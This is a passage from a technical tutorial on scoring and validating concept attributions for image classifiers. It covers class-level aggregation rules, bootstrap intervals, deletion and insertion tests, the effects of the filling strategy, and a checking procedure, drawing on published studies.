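A positive score favours "beagle" and a negative score favours "foxhound". One of the ten beagle concepts had a strongly negative average score, even though it came from pictures of beagles. Another was important for "beagle" in general but much less so for telling the two breeds apart. This comparison is imperfect because the general ranking came from a different method, based on variance, which gives no negative scores. Visser and colleagues provide better evidence by splitting each contrastive score into a part for each logit. Several concepts raised both logits, apparently because they represent features that all hounds share. If a concept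 adds 3.0 to the beagle logit and 2.8 to the foxhound logit, its contrastive score is only 0.2. More of the beagle concepts had clearly positive scores against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often.

Visser and colleagues advise caution about the size of their scores because the ten directions reproduce the activations only approximately. They are more confident in the scores' ranking and signs.

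With either method, noise raises the mean absolute value because positive and negative errors don't cancel. If a concept has no effect but its scores vary at random around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the signed mean approaches 0 as the number of images grows, while the mean absolute value stays near 0.4. A high mean absolute value with a signed mean near 0 may therefore reflect real effects in opposite directions or only noise. Scoring the same images again with more integration steps or new fillings helps to distinguish these cases, because a real effect keeps its sign in each image.

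Reporting the average positive part and the average negative part separately is often clearer. For C these are 0.3 and −0.275. Readers can still calculate the signed mean by adding the two, and the mean absolute value by subtracting the second from the first.

### Total or per pixel

A user can add up the attributions in a concept's mask or divide that sum by the mask's area. The score per pixel for a whole class also depends on how the images are combined, because the same concept can be large in one picture and small in another. Suppose a ball covers 100 pixels in one image, with a total of 2, and 10,000 pixels in another, with a total of 4. The average total is 3. The scores per pixel are 0.02 and 0.0004, and their average, 0.0102, comes almost entirely from the small ball. Dividing the combined total by the combined area instead gives 6/10,100, or about 0.0006, which is 17 times smaller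 and depends mostly on the large ball.

Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, trained a network on brain MRI scans to distinguish healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. They divided each brain into 100 regions, added up the relevance in each region, and divided that total by the region's volume. They preferred this relevance density to the total because earlier studies found that it matched signs of disease better.

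That finding may not carry over to photographs. The scans are aligned to a common reference, so a region has a similar size in each of them, and dividing by volume mainly makes large and small regions comparable. In photographs, a concept's area also depends on its distance from the camera. A total is the natural choice for finding how much of the logit the ball accounts for, and a density for finding which parts of the picture have the most concentrated relevance. After dividing by area, the scores also no longer add up to the average logit.

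Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, use a density to compare real and simulated driving scenes. Developers test driving software on simulated images, and a network can give the same output for a real street and its simulated copy while relying on different things. For each image, the researchers search for a small, smooth change that moves the network's output towards a chosen target. The size of this change at each place serves as the evidence there. They average it over a 16×16 grid, and a segmentation model assigns each grid cell to one of 19 concepts, such as road, building or sky. If concept $k$ covers $A_k$ cells and the evidence in them adds up to $B_k$, its score is

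$$c_k = \frac{B_k}{\max(1, A_k)}.$$

The maximum in the denominator prevents division by zero and gives an absent concept a score of 0. The score in the real image is then subtracted from the score in the simulated one, and this difference is averaged over many pairs. For a network that predicts the steering angle, the score for terrain rose the most in the simulation, by 0.0097, and the score for traffic signs fell the most, by 0.0090.

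A score of 0 can mean that the network ignores a concept or that the concept isn't in the image, and an average over pairs can't distinguish between the two. This matters for small objects. The photographs measure 1,248×376 pixels, and each cell of the steering network's grid covers about 78×24 pixels. The grid takes its labels from single points instead of averaging them, so a traffic sign that falls between these points disappears from the label map. If a sign scores 0.04 in the real image and is missing from the simulated image's map, the difference is −0.04, even if the network uses both signs equally. This could explain some of the fall for traffic signs. Averaging separately over the pairs in which both images contain the concept would show how much.

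### Dividing by the image's total

A plain average gives more weight to images with high logits. Suppose the ball scores 4 in an image whose logit is 20 above the baseline, and 2 in another whose logit is 4 above it. The average score is 3, and the first image contributes twice as much to it as the second, even though the ball accounts for 20% of the logit's rise above the baseline in the first image and 50% in the second. A user who wants each image to count equally can average these percentages, which gives 35%.

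Shares become useless when an image's total is close to zero. In a third image, the ball scores 0.5, but other parts of the picture cancel most of that evidence, and the logit is only 0.05 above the baseline. The ball's share is therefore 1,000%, and the average over the three images jumps to 357%. If the logit were 0.05 below the baseline, the share would be −1,000% and the average −310%. Such images aren't rare, since they include the difficult pictures in which evidence for and against the class is balanced.

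One solution is to add before dividing:

$$\frac{\sum_n R_c(x_n)}{\sum_n \big[f(x_n) - f(x')\big]}.$$

For the three images, this gives 6.5/24.05, or 27%, and it stays at 27% if the last total is −0.05. But images with high logits again have more weight.

Another solution is to divide by the total of the absolute attributions, which is zero only if every attribution is. Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, do this for a network that outlines organs in CT scans of the chest. The network assigns one of 17 labels to each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Explaining every label separately would produce around a billion attributions per scan. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reduce these to a table of 17 rows and 17 columns, which shows, for example, how much the region of the heart contributes to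 the outline of the aorta. If $a_i$ is the attribution of voxel $i$ for the aorta, the entry for region $M$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in M} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

They average each entry over the scans. All the scans contained all the structures, so the question of absent concepts didn't arise.

Absolute values in the numerator inflate the scores of large regions with weak, noisy attributions. If the background fills 90% of a scan with random attributions of about 0.001 per voxel, and an organ fills the other 10% with real attributions of 0.005, the background gets 64% of the total. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention the option of summing only the positive or only the negative attributions, but this doesn't remove the noise. For concept masks, a signed sum in the numerator with absolute values only in the denominator is better. The result always lies between −1 and 1, and most of the random background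 cancels in the numerator. The noise still enlarges the denominator, so the shares are useful for comparing concepts but not as percentages of the logit.

Singh and colleagues use yet another scale. They express a region's relevance as its distance from what one would expect in a healthy person of the same age and sex, with the same brain size and scanner strength:

$$W = \frac{\text{observed relevance} - \text{expected relevance}}{\text{standard deviation among healthy people}}.$$

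The standard deviation is that of the residuals after adjusting for age and the other variables. If a region has a density of 0.9 where 0.5 is expected, and the standard deviation is 0.2, then $W$ is 2. A similar comparison could help with photographs. The tyres of police vans scored 3.7 with the VGG16, but if tyres also raise the police van logit by about 3.5 in pictures of ordinary vans, they explain little about how the network distinguishes police vans from other vans. A user can check this by applying the same masks to images from a comparison class and using the same logit.

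### Means, maxima and percentiles

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) use a maximum instead of a mean to score concepts for a class. They tested whether concept explanations help a language model predict the decisions of text classifiers, such as which occupation a classifier will infer from a short biography. In each text, a concept's score is its strength multiplied by the slope of the classifier's output with respect to it. For the class score, they take the concept's highest score among all texts that the classifier assigned to that class. They then divide this by the sum of the absolute class scores of all concepts.

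The maximum identifies concepts that can matter a great deal, even if they rarely do. But it depends on a single image and cannot fall as the user adds more, so a class with 1,000 images tends to have higher scores than one with 50. It also hides evidence against the class. A concept with scores of −3, −2 and −0.1 gets a class score of −0.1 and looks irrelevant.

Dividing by the sum over all concepts makes each score depend on how many concepts there are. Poché and colleagues show the language model only concepts with at least about 5% of the total for some class. No more than 20 concepts can meet this threshold for one class. If 500 concepts were equally important, each would have 0.2% of the total and none would meet it.

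The classifier in *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) represents each kind of object as a box with features on its surface, and compares these with the features of a picture. For each image, they add up the relevance at all places that match a concept. They then take a high percentile of these sums over the training images, such as the 90th, which is the value that 90% of the images don't exceed. They chose this as a compromise, to capture high relevance without depending on outliers.

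A percentile has a sharp cut-off based on how often a concept occurs. If a concept scores 5 in 11% of the images and 0 in the rest, its 90th percentile is 5, but if it occurs in only 9%, its 90th percentile is 0. The user therefore needs to take the percentile over the images of one class. In a dataset with twelve equally common classes, a concept that occurs in only one class is present in at most 8.3% of all images, so its 90th percentile over the whole dataset would always be 0.

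Applied to the three concepts in the four-image example, six rules put each concept first twice:

| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all images | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.025 | A |
| Median over all images | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | A |
| Mean over images with the concept | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.025 | B |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | B |
| Mean absolute value | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.575 | C |
| 90th percentile | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | C |

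(With only four images, the 90th percentile lies between the two highest scores, so the table interpolates between them.)

The published methods also differ in what they measure in a single image, so their class scores aren't comparable with each other:

| Source | Score in one image | How the images are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Vielhaben and colleagues | Signed sum over the mask, or effect of removal | Mean over the class |
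| Visser and colleagues | Signed part of the difference between two logits | Mean and mean absolute value over a chosen set |
| Posada-Moreno and colleagues | Sum of absolute slopes over the mask | Mean over images with the concept, divided by the top score |
| Safaei and colleagues | Evidence per grid cell | Mean difference over pairs of images |
| Poché and colleagues | Strength times slope | Maximum over texts predicted as the class, divided by the sum over concepts |
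| Pham and colleagues | Sum of relevance over matching places | High percentile over training images |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | Share of the absolute attributions | Mean over scans |

The signed mean over all labelled images is the best default for concept masks. It is the only one of the six rules whose scores add up to the average logit, and dividing it by the concept's frequency gives the mean over images with the concept. The maximum and the percentile are more useful for choosing images to look at.

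### Subgroups behind an average

The average score for a class may not be close to the score of any single image. Suppose emergency lights score 0.5 in 60 pictures taken by day, when they are off, and 6 in 40 pictures taken at night. The mean is 2.7, which is far from both scores. A histogram of the image scores would show the two groups.

Averaging only over images with the concept can even reverse a ranking, because each concept then has its own set of images. In this example, livery scores higher than windows both in close-up pictures and in distant ones:

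| Pictures | Livery: pictures with it | Livery: score | Windows: pictures with them | Windows: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | 20 | 9 | 80 | 8 |
| Distant | 80 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 6.8 |

Windows come first overall because they mostly appear in close-ups, where both concepts score highly. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. To avoid it, a user can compare the two concepts using only pictures that contain both.

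When the groups aren't known in advance, the image scores can help to find them. Singh and colleagues describe each participant by a list of numbers, including the relevance of selected brain regions and measurements of the brain's anatomy. A clustering algorithm starts with every participant as a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups that add the least variation within groups when combined. For a classifier of photographs, each list would contain the concept relevances of one picture. A user could cluster the pictures of a class by these lists and publish a separate average for each cluster. If one cluster of police vans has high scores for livery and another for lights, the network recognises the class in at least two ways. But clustering algorithms return groups even when there are none, so it helps to look at the pictures and check whether the groups differ in something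 recognisable.

### What to publish with the class score

The most important additions are the concept's frequency and the threshold that defines when it counts as present. Readers can use the frequency to convert the mean over all images into the mean over images with the concept. The median mask area, as a percentage of the image, shows whether a high total may be due to size.

The spread of the image scores shows how well the average describes individual images. The 10th and 90th percentiles are more informative than a standard deviation when the scores form separate groups or most of them are zero. Safaei and colleagues report percentiles of the difference for each concept so that developers can set limits for critical concepts such as road and lane markings. For C, a reader would learn more from even the lowest and highest scores, −0.6 and 0.6, than from the mean of 0.025.

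Readers also need to see example pictures. Vielhaben and colleagues show the ones that match a concept most closely, since these usually give the best impression of what it represents. In an appendix they add four pictures chosen at random, which show how consistently the concept appears. Publishing only the best matches makes a concept look clearer and more common than it is.

The last addition is an interval for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of images. The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate one:

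1. From the $N$ images of the class, draw $N$ at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the class score of every concept from this sample.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. For each concept, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores.

This takes almost no computation, because the image scores already exist. In the four-image example, concept B's average depends on a single image, and a sample of four misses that image 32% of the time. B's interval runs from 0 to 0.525, so its average of 0.175 is very uncertain. A's average is higher than B's in only 74% of the samples.

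A comparison of two concepts should use the difference between their scores in each image, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the order is clear. With VGG16, livery scored 8.0 and windows 7.8. If the difference between them had a standard deviation of 3 across 50 test images, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −0.6 to 1.0, and the data would not settle which concept matters more. Livery's lead of 7.5 over street would be well outside the margin of error.

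The bootstrap assumes that the images are independent, but they often aren't. The 2,126 image pairs in Safaei and colleagues' study are frames from only five driving sequences, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. One of the datasets that Posada-Moreno and colleagues used consists of small patches cut from 500 photographs of 25 pieces of carbon fibre fabric. Resampling single frames or patches would make the intervals far too narrow. Resampling whole sequences or whole pieces of fabric is better, but with only five sequences the estimate is still rough.

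An interval calculated across images also leaves out errors that all the images share, such as the low scores that grey tarmac gets with a grey baseline, so it can be narrow around a wrong value. The user can show this by repeating the calculation with a second baseline, filling or set of masks and reporting both intervals.

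## Checking whether a concept ranking can be trusted

A user can check a concept ranking by repeating it with another attribution method. Vielhaben and colleagues did this for 42 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with concepts from VGG16's last convolutional layer. They scored every concept with integrated gradients (IG) and with prediction difference analysis (PDA). They applied each method to the pixels and, separately, to the hidden layer's activations. For PDA, they filled each region 100 times with values from training images. They then compared the class-wise scores by Spearman rank correlation and took the median over the 42 classes:

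| | IG, activations | IG, pixels | PDA, activations | PDA, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| IG, pixels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| PDA, activations | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| PDA, pixels | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

IG and PDA agreed with each other as closely as the two versions of PDA did. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the ranking is consistent across the methods, although the scores differ.

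### What agreement can show

If $d_c$ is the difference between the two ranks of concept $c$, the Spearman correlation for five concepts is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_c d_c^2 .$$

Swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.9. Of the 120 possible orderings, one matches a given ranking and four differ from it by one such swap. For a single class, a random ordering therefore has a 5 in 120 chance, or about 4%, of reaching 0.9 or more. Random rankings would reach 0.9 in about two of the 42 classes, but a median of 0.9 means that at least half the classes reached it, so luck doesn't explain the result.

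Much of the agreement could still come from both methods simply separating the object from the background. Suppose three of the five concepts belong to the object and two to the background, and both methods rank the object's concepts higher but order them at random within each group. The correlation would then average 0.75 and be at least 0.9 for about one class in three. Calculating the correlation among the object's concepts alone is more informative, but it requires many classes because three concepts have only six possible orderings.

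A correlation of 0.9 also doesn't show which concepts changed places. In the police van scores from VGG16, swapping livery (8.0) and windows (7.8) would give the same 0.9 as swapping tyres (3.7) and street (0.5), although only the second swap would meaningfully change the explanation.

The methods can agree perfectly and still share an error. All four sets of scores used the same masks, so if the mask for tyres also covered part of the livery, every method could include that part's relevance in the tyres' score. The substitutes for missing information were also similar, since neither the dataset mean nor random training values depend on the rest of the picture. The table is good evidence that the choice between IG and PDA seldom changes the order much for these masks, but checking whether the order is right requires a different test.

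### Deleting and inserting concepts

Deletion tests began with single pixels, under the name pixel flipping. The user removes pixels from the most to the least relevant and records the classifier's output. By the definition in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), an explanation is more successful the smaller the area under the resulting curve. For concepts, the test works as follows:

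1. Rank the concepts in the image by their scores.
2. Fill the region of the top concept and record the output.
3. Fill the next concept's region as well, and continue until all are gone.
4. Average the recorded outputs, including the one for the original picture. This average represents the area under the curve.
5. Repeat this for many images and average the results.

An insertion test starts with every concept hidden and restores them from the top of the ranking down. A higher average is better in this test, because the prediction recovers early when the ranking is good.

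Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "basketball". Removing the ball lowers it to 0.5, removing the hoop lowers it to 0.6, and removing both lowers it to 0.1. Removing the floor has no effect. Deleting the ball, then the hoop, then the floor gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.40. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of 0.625. Inserting the ball, then the hoop, then the floor produces the same four pictures as the reverse deletion, so its average is also 0.625.

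An average of 0.40 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two reference points, a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. The search takes a lot of computation for pixels but little for concepts. Five concepts give only 32 possible pictures, including the original, and the classifier's outputs for these pictures determine the results of all 120 orderings. In the basketball example, the six orderings average 0.52 and the best scores 0.40. But ranking the hoop before the ball gives 0.425, so the test hardly separates the two best rankings.

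A steep drop can also come from confusing the network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, compared three attribution methods by pixel flipping. Flipping pixels in IG's order lowered the output fastest at first, but the curve then flattened. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that mislead a network, and notes that the other two methods did not lead to them. Removing whole concepts is less likely to cause this problem than removing scattered pixels, but a filled region can still look unnatural.

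### Deleting concepts inside the network

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, avoid filling the picture by deleting concepts from the activations. They approximate an image's activations $a$ in a hidden layer as a weighted sum of concept vectors:

$$a \approx \sum_i u_i v_i .$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$, and $u_i$ is the concept's strength in the image. To delete a concept, a user sets its strength to 0 and passes the rest of the sum through the remaining layers. Insertion starts with every strength at 0. The user can delete two concepts separately even if they are in the same place.

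Their third test, µFidelity, deletes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of each group's scores. Unlike deletion and insertion, it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Fel and colleagues compared eight scoring methods at four depths of a ResNet50 on ten ImageNet classes. The scores were generally more faithful in later layers on all three tests.

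For the penultimate layer, they prove that IG, occlusion (removing one concept at a time) and two other methods achieve the best possible result on all three tests. The logit there is a weighted sum of the activations, so with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ it becomes

$$z = b + \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot w).$$

Deleting concept $i$ always lowers the logit by $c_i = u_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$, whatever else has already gone. Deleting the concepts from the largest $c_i$ to the smallest therefore gives the lowest possible curve. Occlusion measures $c_i$ directly, and IG with a baseline of 0 gives the same value. (The paper's appendix arrives at half this value for IG, which would violate completeness, but a constant factor doesn't affect the ranking.)

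The plain gradient gives only $v_i \cdot w$ and can rank the concepts differently. Suppose one concept has a strength of 0.5 and a gradient of 4, and another has a strength of 3 and a gradient of 1. The gradient ranks the first concept higher, but deleting it lowers the logit by only 2, compared with 3 for the second.

The proof assumes that the logit is linear in the activations, that a strength of 0 represents absence, and that the weighted sum reproduces the activations exactly. The last assumption is far from true. With the decomposition that Fel and colleagues prefer, the relative reconstruction error in ResNet50's last layer was 0.57, where 0 would be perfect. The scores are therefore optimal for the reconstructed activations, and the test leaves out a substantial part of the original ones. The proof also doesn't cover SSCCD's masks when the user scores pixels, because many non-linear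 layers lie between the pixels and the logit.

### Testing a removal score by removal

The optimality proof is simple partly because the test deletes concepts the same way occlusion scores them. The same circularity arises with images if PDA and the deletion test use the same single filling. The test's first step then removes the concept with the largest drop, so no other choice could do better at that step.

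Suppose a network gives "basketball" a probability of 0.9. Covering the ball with grey lowers this to 0.6, and covering the gym floor with grey lowers it to 0.4, because such a large grey area disrupts the prediction. When an inpainter fills the same regions, the probability falls to 0.3 without the ball and to 0.85 without the floor. PDA therefore ranks the floor first with grey and the ball first with the inpainter, and a deletion test appears to confirm whichever ranking was made with the same filling.

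A concept with a low removal score can still lower the logit sharply when it is removed at a later step. In the earlier invented picture of a police van, livery or lights alone adds 6 to the logit, and having both adds no more. Suppose windows add another 1. PDA scores livery and lights 0 and windows 1, so the deletion order is windows, livery, lights. The logits are 7, 6, 6 and 0, with an average of 4.75. IG scores livery and lights 3 each and windows 1, so the order is livery, lights, windows. The logits are then 7, 7, 1 and 0, with an average of 3.75. IG's lower average is the better result, even though the test removes concepts exactly as PDA does. Using the same filling as the test therefore helps PDA but does not guarantee that it will do better.

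Vielhaben and colleagues ran a deletion test on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet50, comparing SSCCD with ACE, an earlier method based on superpixels. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of hidden pixels, because a method with larger concepts would otherwise seem to do better. Accuracy fell fastest with SSCCD. However, they ranked SSCCD's concepts by PDA with the same inpainting algorithm that the test used, and did so separately for each image, whereas ACE had only one TCAV ranking per class. The result therefore favours SSCCD as a whole procedure, but doesn't show how much of its lead comes from better concepts. They acknowledge that the results may depend strongly on how the hidden pixels are filled in, and that a fair comparison should change only the discovery method or only the scores.

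### How much the filling decides

Blücher and colleagues measured this dependence in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy*. On 100 ImageNet pictures, they ranked four attribution methods, some in more than one variant, and a random order. They used 40 versions of the test, combining five ways of filling the removed regions, four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two ResNet50 networks with different training. They ran each version twice, removing either the most or the least influential regions first. The 40 versions gave 17 different rankings of the methods for one removal order and 23 for the other.

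Three of the methods illustrate the problem: IG, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. With fillings from training images, IG ranked first of the three when the most influential regions were replaced first, and last when the least influential were replaced first. With fillings from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, the two results were reversed. A researcher who reported only one of the four results could present IG as either the best or the worst of the three.

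A random order explains why the direction matters. If random deletion leaves an average output of 0.2, removing the most influential regions first can lower this average by at most 0.2, but removing the least influential first can raise it by up to 0.8. With a filling that leaves the average at 0.8, these limits are the other way round. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

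$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least first}} - A_{\text{most first}} .$$

They call this the symmetric relevance gain. Its maximum is 1 for every filling, and a random ranking scores 0 on average. In the basketball example it is 0.625 − 0.40 = 0.225. Across the 40 versions, using this measure reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

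In a final comparison with 25 superpixels and a classical inpainting algorithm, Shapley values scored 0.47, PDA 0.33 and IG 0.23. However, PDA and the Shapley values used the same inpainting as the test, while IG used a baseline of zero. To see how much a match helps, Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with four fillings and tested each set with all four. The matching filling came first in three of the four tests. When the test used inpainting, the other fillings scored 0.05 to 0.07 lower than inpainting. Blücher and colleagues did not report this test for PDA, but if PDA gained as much from the match, it would score 0.26 to 0.28 without it, and its lead over IG would shrink from 0.10 to between 0.03 and 0.05.

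They find it reassuring that Shapley values with the worst mismatch still scored 0.40, above LRP at 0.35. The filling therefore doesn't fully determine the result, but a small lead when the fillings match is weak evidence that a method is better. A user who tests concept rankings should score the concepts with one filling, delete them with another, and then swap the two. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes of settings can greatly alter an evaluation's outcome, and it similarly recommends ranking methods across many settings so that nobody can pick a convenient one.

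### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct ranking in a deletion test, but a user can create a test with a known answer by writing the classifier by hand. Suppose its logit is 4 times the average red in the left half of the picture plus 2 times the average blue in the right half. If both colours are at full strength and the baseline is black, the left half must score 4 and the right half 2, with either IG or PDA. Adding 3 times the product of the two averages to the logit raises the IG scores to 5.5 and 3.5 and the PDA scores to 7 and 5. A program that gives other numbers has an error, such as a missing colour channel or absolute values in place of signed ones. This test checks the calculation, but not whether masks fit the concepts of a real network.

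Researchers can also train a network on artificial pictures in which a chosen concept determines the label. The network may learn a different rule from the intended one. In De Santis and colleagues' experiment, one network recognised zebras by the absence of two letters. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of each concept in the trained network.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) makes such measurements easier with a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. Generating the image again without a beak or a wing leaves no gap to fill. Comparing the network's outputs with and without a part gives a reference value for that part's removal score. This value is not a direct reference for an IG sum, because IG treats interactions between parts differently.

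### Hide and Seek

Tokas and colleagues compare their method, Hide and Seek, with what they call ground-truth attributions for ordinary photographs. For a concept such as "smiling", SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, finds the 50 best-matching pictures in a database and marks the patches most similar to the concept, about 7% of each picture. The procedure then tries seven ways of altering these patches, such as blurring them, blacking them out or shifting their hue. It keeps the alteration that moves SigLIP's representation of the picture closest to the direction of the concept, and measures how much the classifier's probability drops.

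For the ground truth, Tokas and colleagues used human outlines for 26 concepts in celebrity portraits and automatic outlines for 103 concepts in everyday scenes. They filled each outlined region with black and averaged the drop in probability over 100 pictures. The table shows the rank correlation between these averages and the scores from Hide and Seek:

| Pictures | ResNet18 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
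|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

These correlations are higher than those for TCAV and for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which imitate the classifier with a simpler model based on concepts. The best bottleneck model reached 0.29 on portraits and 0.21 on everyday scenes. But Tokas and colleagues recognise that the ground truth is itself a masking score, which may favour Hide and Seek. The low agreement between two removal scores for the same network is more surprising. The scores use different images, masks and fillings, and Hide and Seek also divides each average by its standard deviation. The lowest correlation was 0.26, so a concept ranking based on removal can clearly depend on such details.

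Tokas and colleagues also retrieved the portraits from two other collections of faces. The correlation for the ResNet18 fell from 0.62 to 0.57 with the first collection and 0.46 with the second, where the pictures were cropped so closely that concepts such as necklaces were often missing. Changing the size of the masks had little effect on the correlation over a wide range, but it fell sharply once the masks were too small to hide the concept.

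To answer the objection of circularity, they ran an experiment closer to a test with known answers. They added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in eleven steps, and trained a network at each step. As the networks relied more on the block, their accuracy on clean pictures fell further below their accuracy on pictures with it. The average size of the scores for real concepts should fall at the same time, giving a positive correlation. The correlation for Hide and Seek was 0.85 on portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes. For TCAV it was 0.27 and −0.42, neither of them statistically significant.

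This is good evidence that Hide and Seek detects when a network stops relying on real concepts in general. But the test averages over all concepts, so swapping their scores wouldn't change the result, and it therefore can't support the ranking. A more direct test of the ranking would be to score the coloured block as a concept too, since it should move up as the network comes to depend on it.

### A short checking procedure

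A user without artificial data can still find many faults by changing one part of the procedure at a time:

1. **Check the completeness gap.** Compare the sum of the IG scores with the change in the output, then double the number of steps and see whether any mask score moves.
2. **Vary the baseline and the filling.** Use at least two of each that differ in kind, and look at some of the filled pictures to see whether the concept has gone.
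3. **Shift the mask.** Move it by half a grid cell in each direction, which is 8 pixels for a 14×14 grid, and score it again.
4. **Compare with random masks of equal area.** Place the same shape at random positions in the picture and score each one.
5. **Resample the images.** Calculate bootstrap intervals for the differences between concepts.

A concept's score normally changes somewhat when its mask is shifted. A round mask 40 pixels across still covers 75% of its original area after a shift of 8 pixels, so if relevance is spread evenly within that area and is zero outside it, the score should fall by about a quarter. A much larger drop means the score depends on a narrow strip near the mask's border. If the score rises, the original mask probably missed part of the relevant region.

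With IG, scoring random masks takes no further runs of the classifier. If a mask's shape is equally likely to land anywhere in the image, wrapping around at the edges, its average score is its share of the image area times the total attribution. Suppose the logit is 20 above the baseline, so the total attribution is 20. A livery mask that covers 10% of the image would average 2 at random positions, so a score of 8 is four times as high. A street mask that covers 30% would average 6, so its score of 0.5 is far below what you would expect from its size. The spread of the random scores shows how unusual the concept's score is. If the concept is no different from a random region, it will score higher than all of 99 random masks only 1% of the time.

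For PDA, random masks also show how much damage the filling itself does. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that the drop in pixel flipping comes partly from lost information and partly from the pictures becoming unnatural. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) therefore measures every attribution method by how much its result differs from that of random removal. For concepts, the random regions should keep the shape of the mask, because scattered pixels damage a picture differently. Some regions will overlap the object, which makes the comparison stricter. Confining them to the background makes it too easy for a concept to look important.

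A classifier may use different strategies for different images of a class, even when the bootstrap interval is narrow. Fel and colleagues count how often each concept ranks first in single images, and measure the classifier's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked first in about 90% of the images. When a pile of round, yellow objects ranked first, only 40% of the predictions were correct. Counting first places takes no extra computation, and it shows whether the class ranking describes most of the images or only their average.

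If two concepts exchange places in any of these checks, the user should report them as tied, or state the settings under which each one leads. The kind of change that alters the ranking also indicates what to examine next:

| What alters the ranking | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| More integration steps | The IG scores have not settled | Keep doubling the steps |
| Another baseline | A concept's colour is close to one of the baselines | Report the scores for each baseline |
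| Another filling | One filling restores the concept or confuses the network | Inspect the filled pictures and reject unsuitable fillings |
| PDA in place of IG, with matching substitutes | Concepts duplicate or need each other | Remove them in pairs and measure the joint effect |
| A small shift of the mask | The relevance lies near the border | Redraw the mask or use a finer layer |
| Subtracting the score of random masks | The score reflects area, or damage from the filling | Report the difference from random masks |
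| Other images of the class | There are too few images, or the class contains distinct groups | Add images or score the groups separately |
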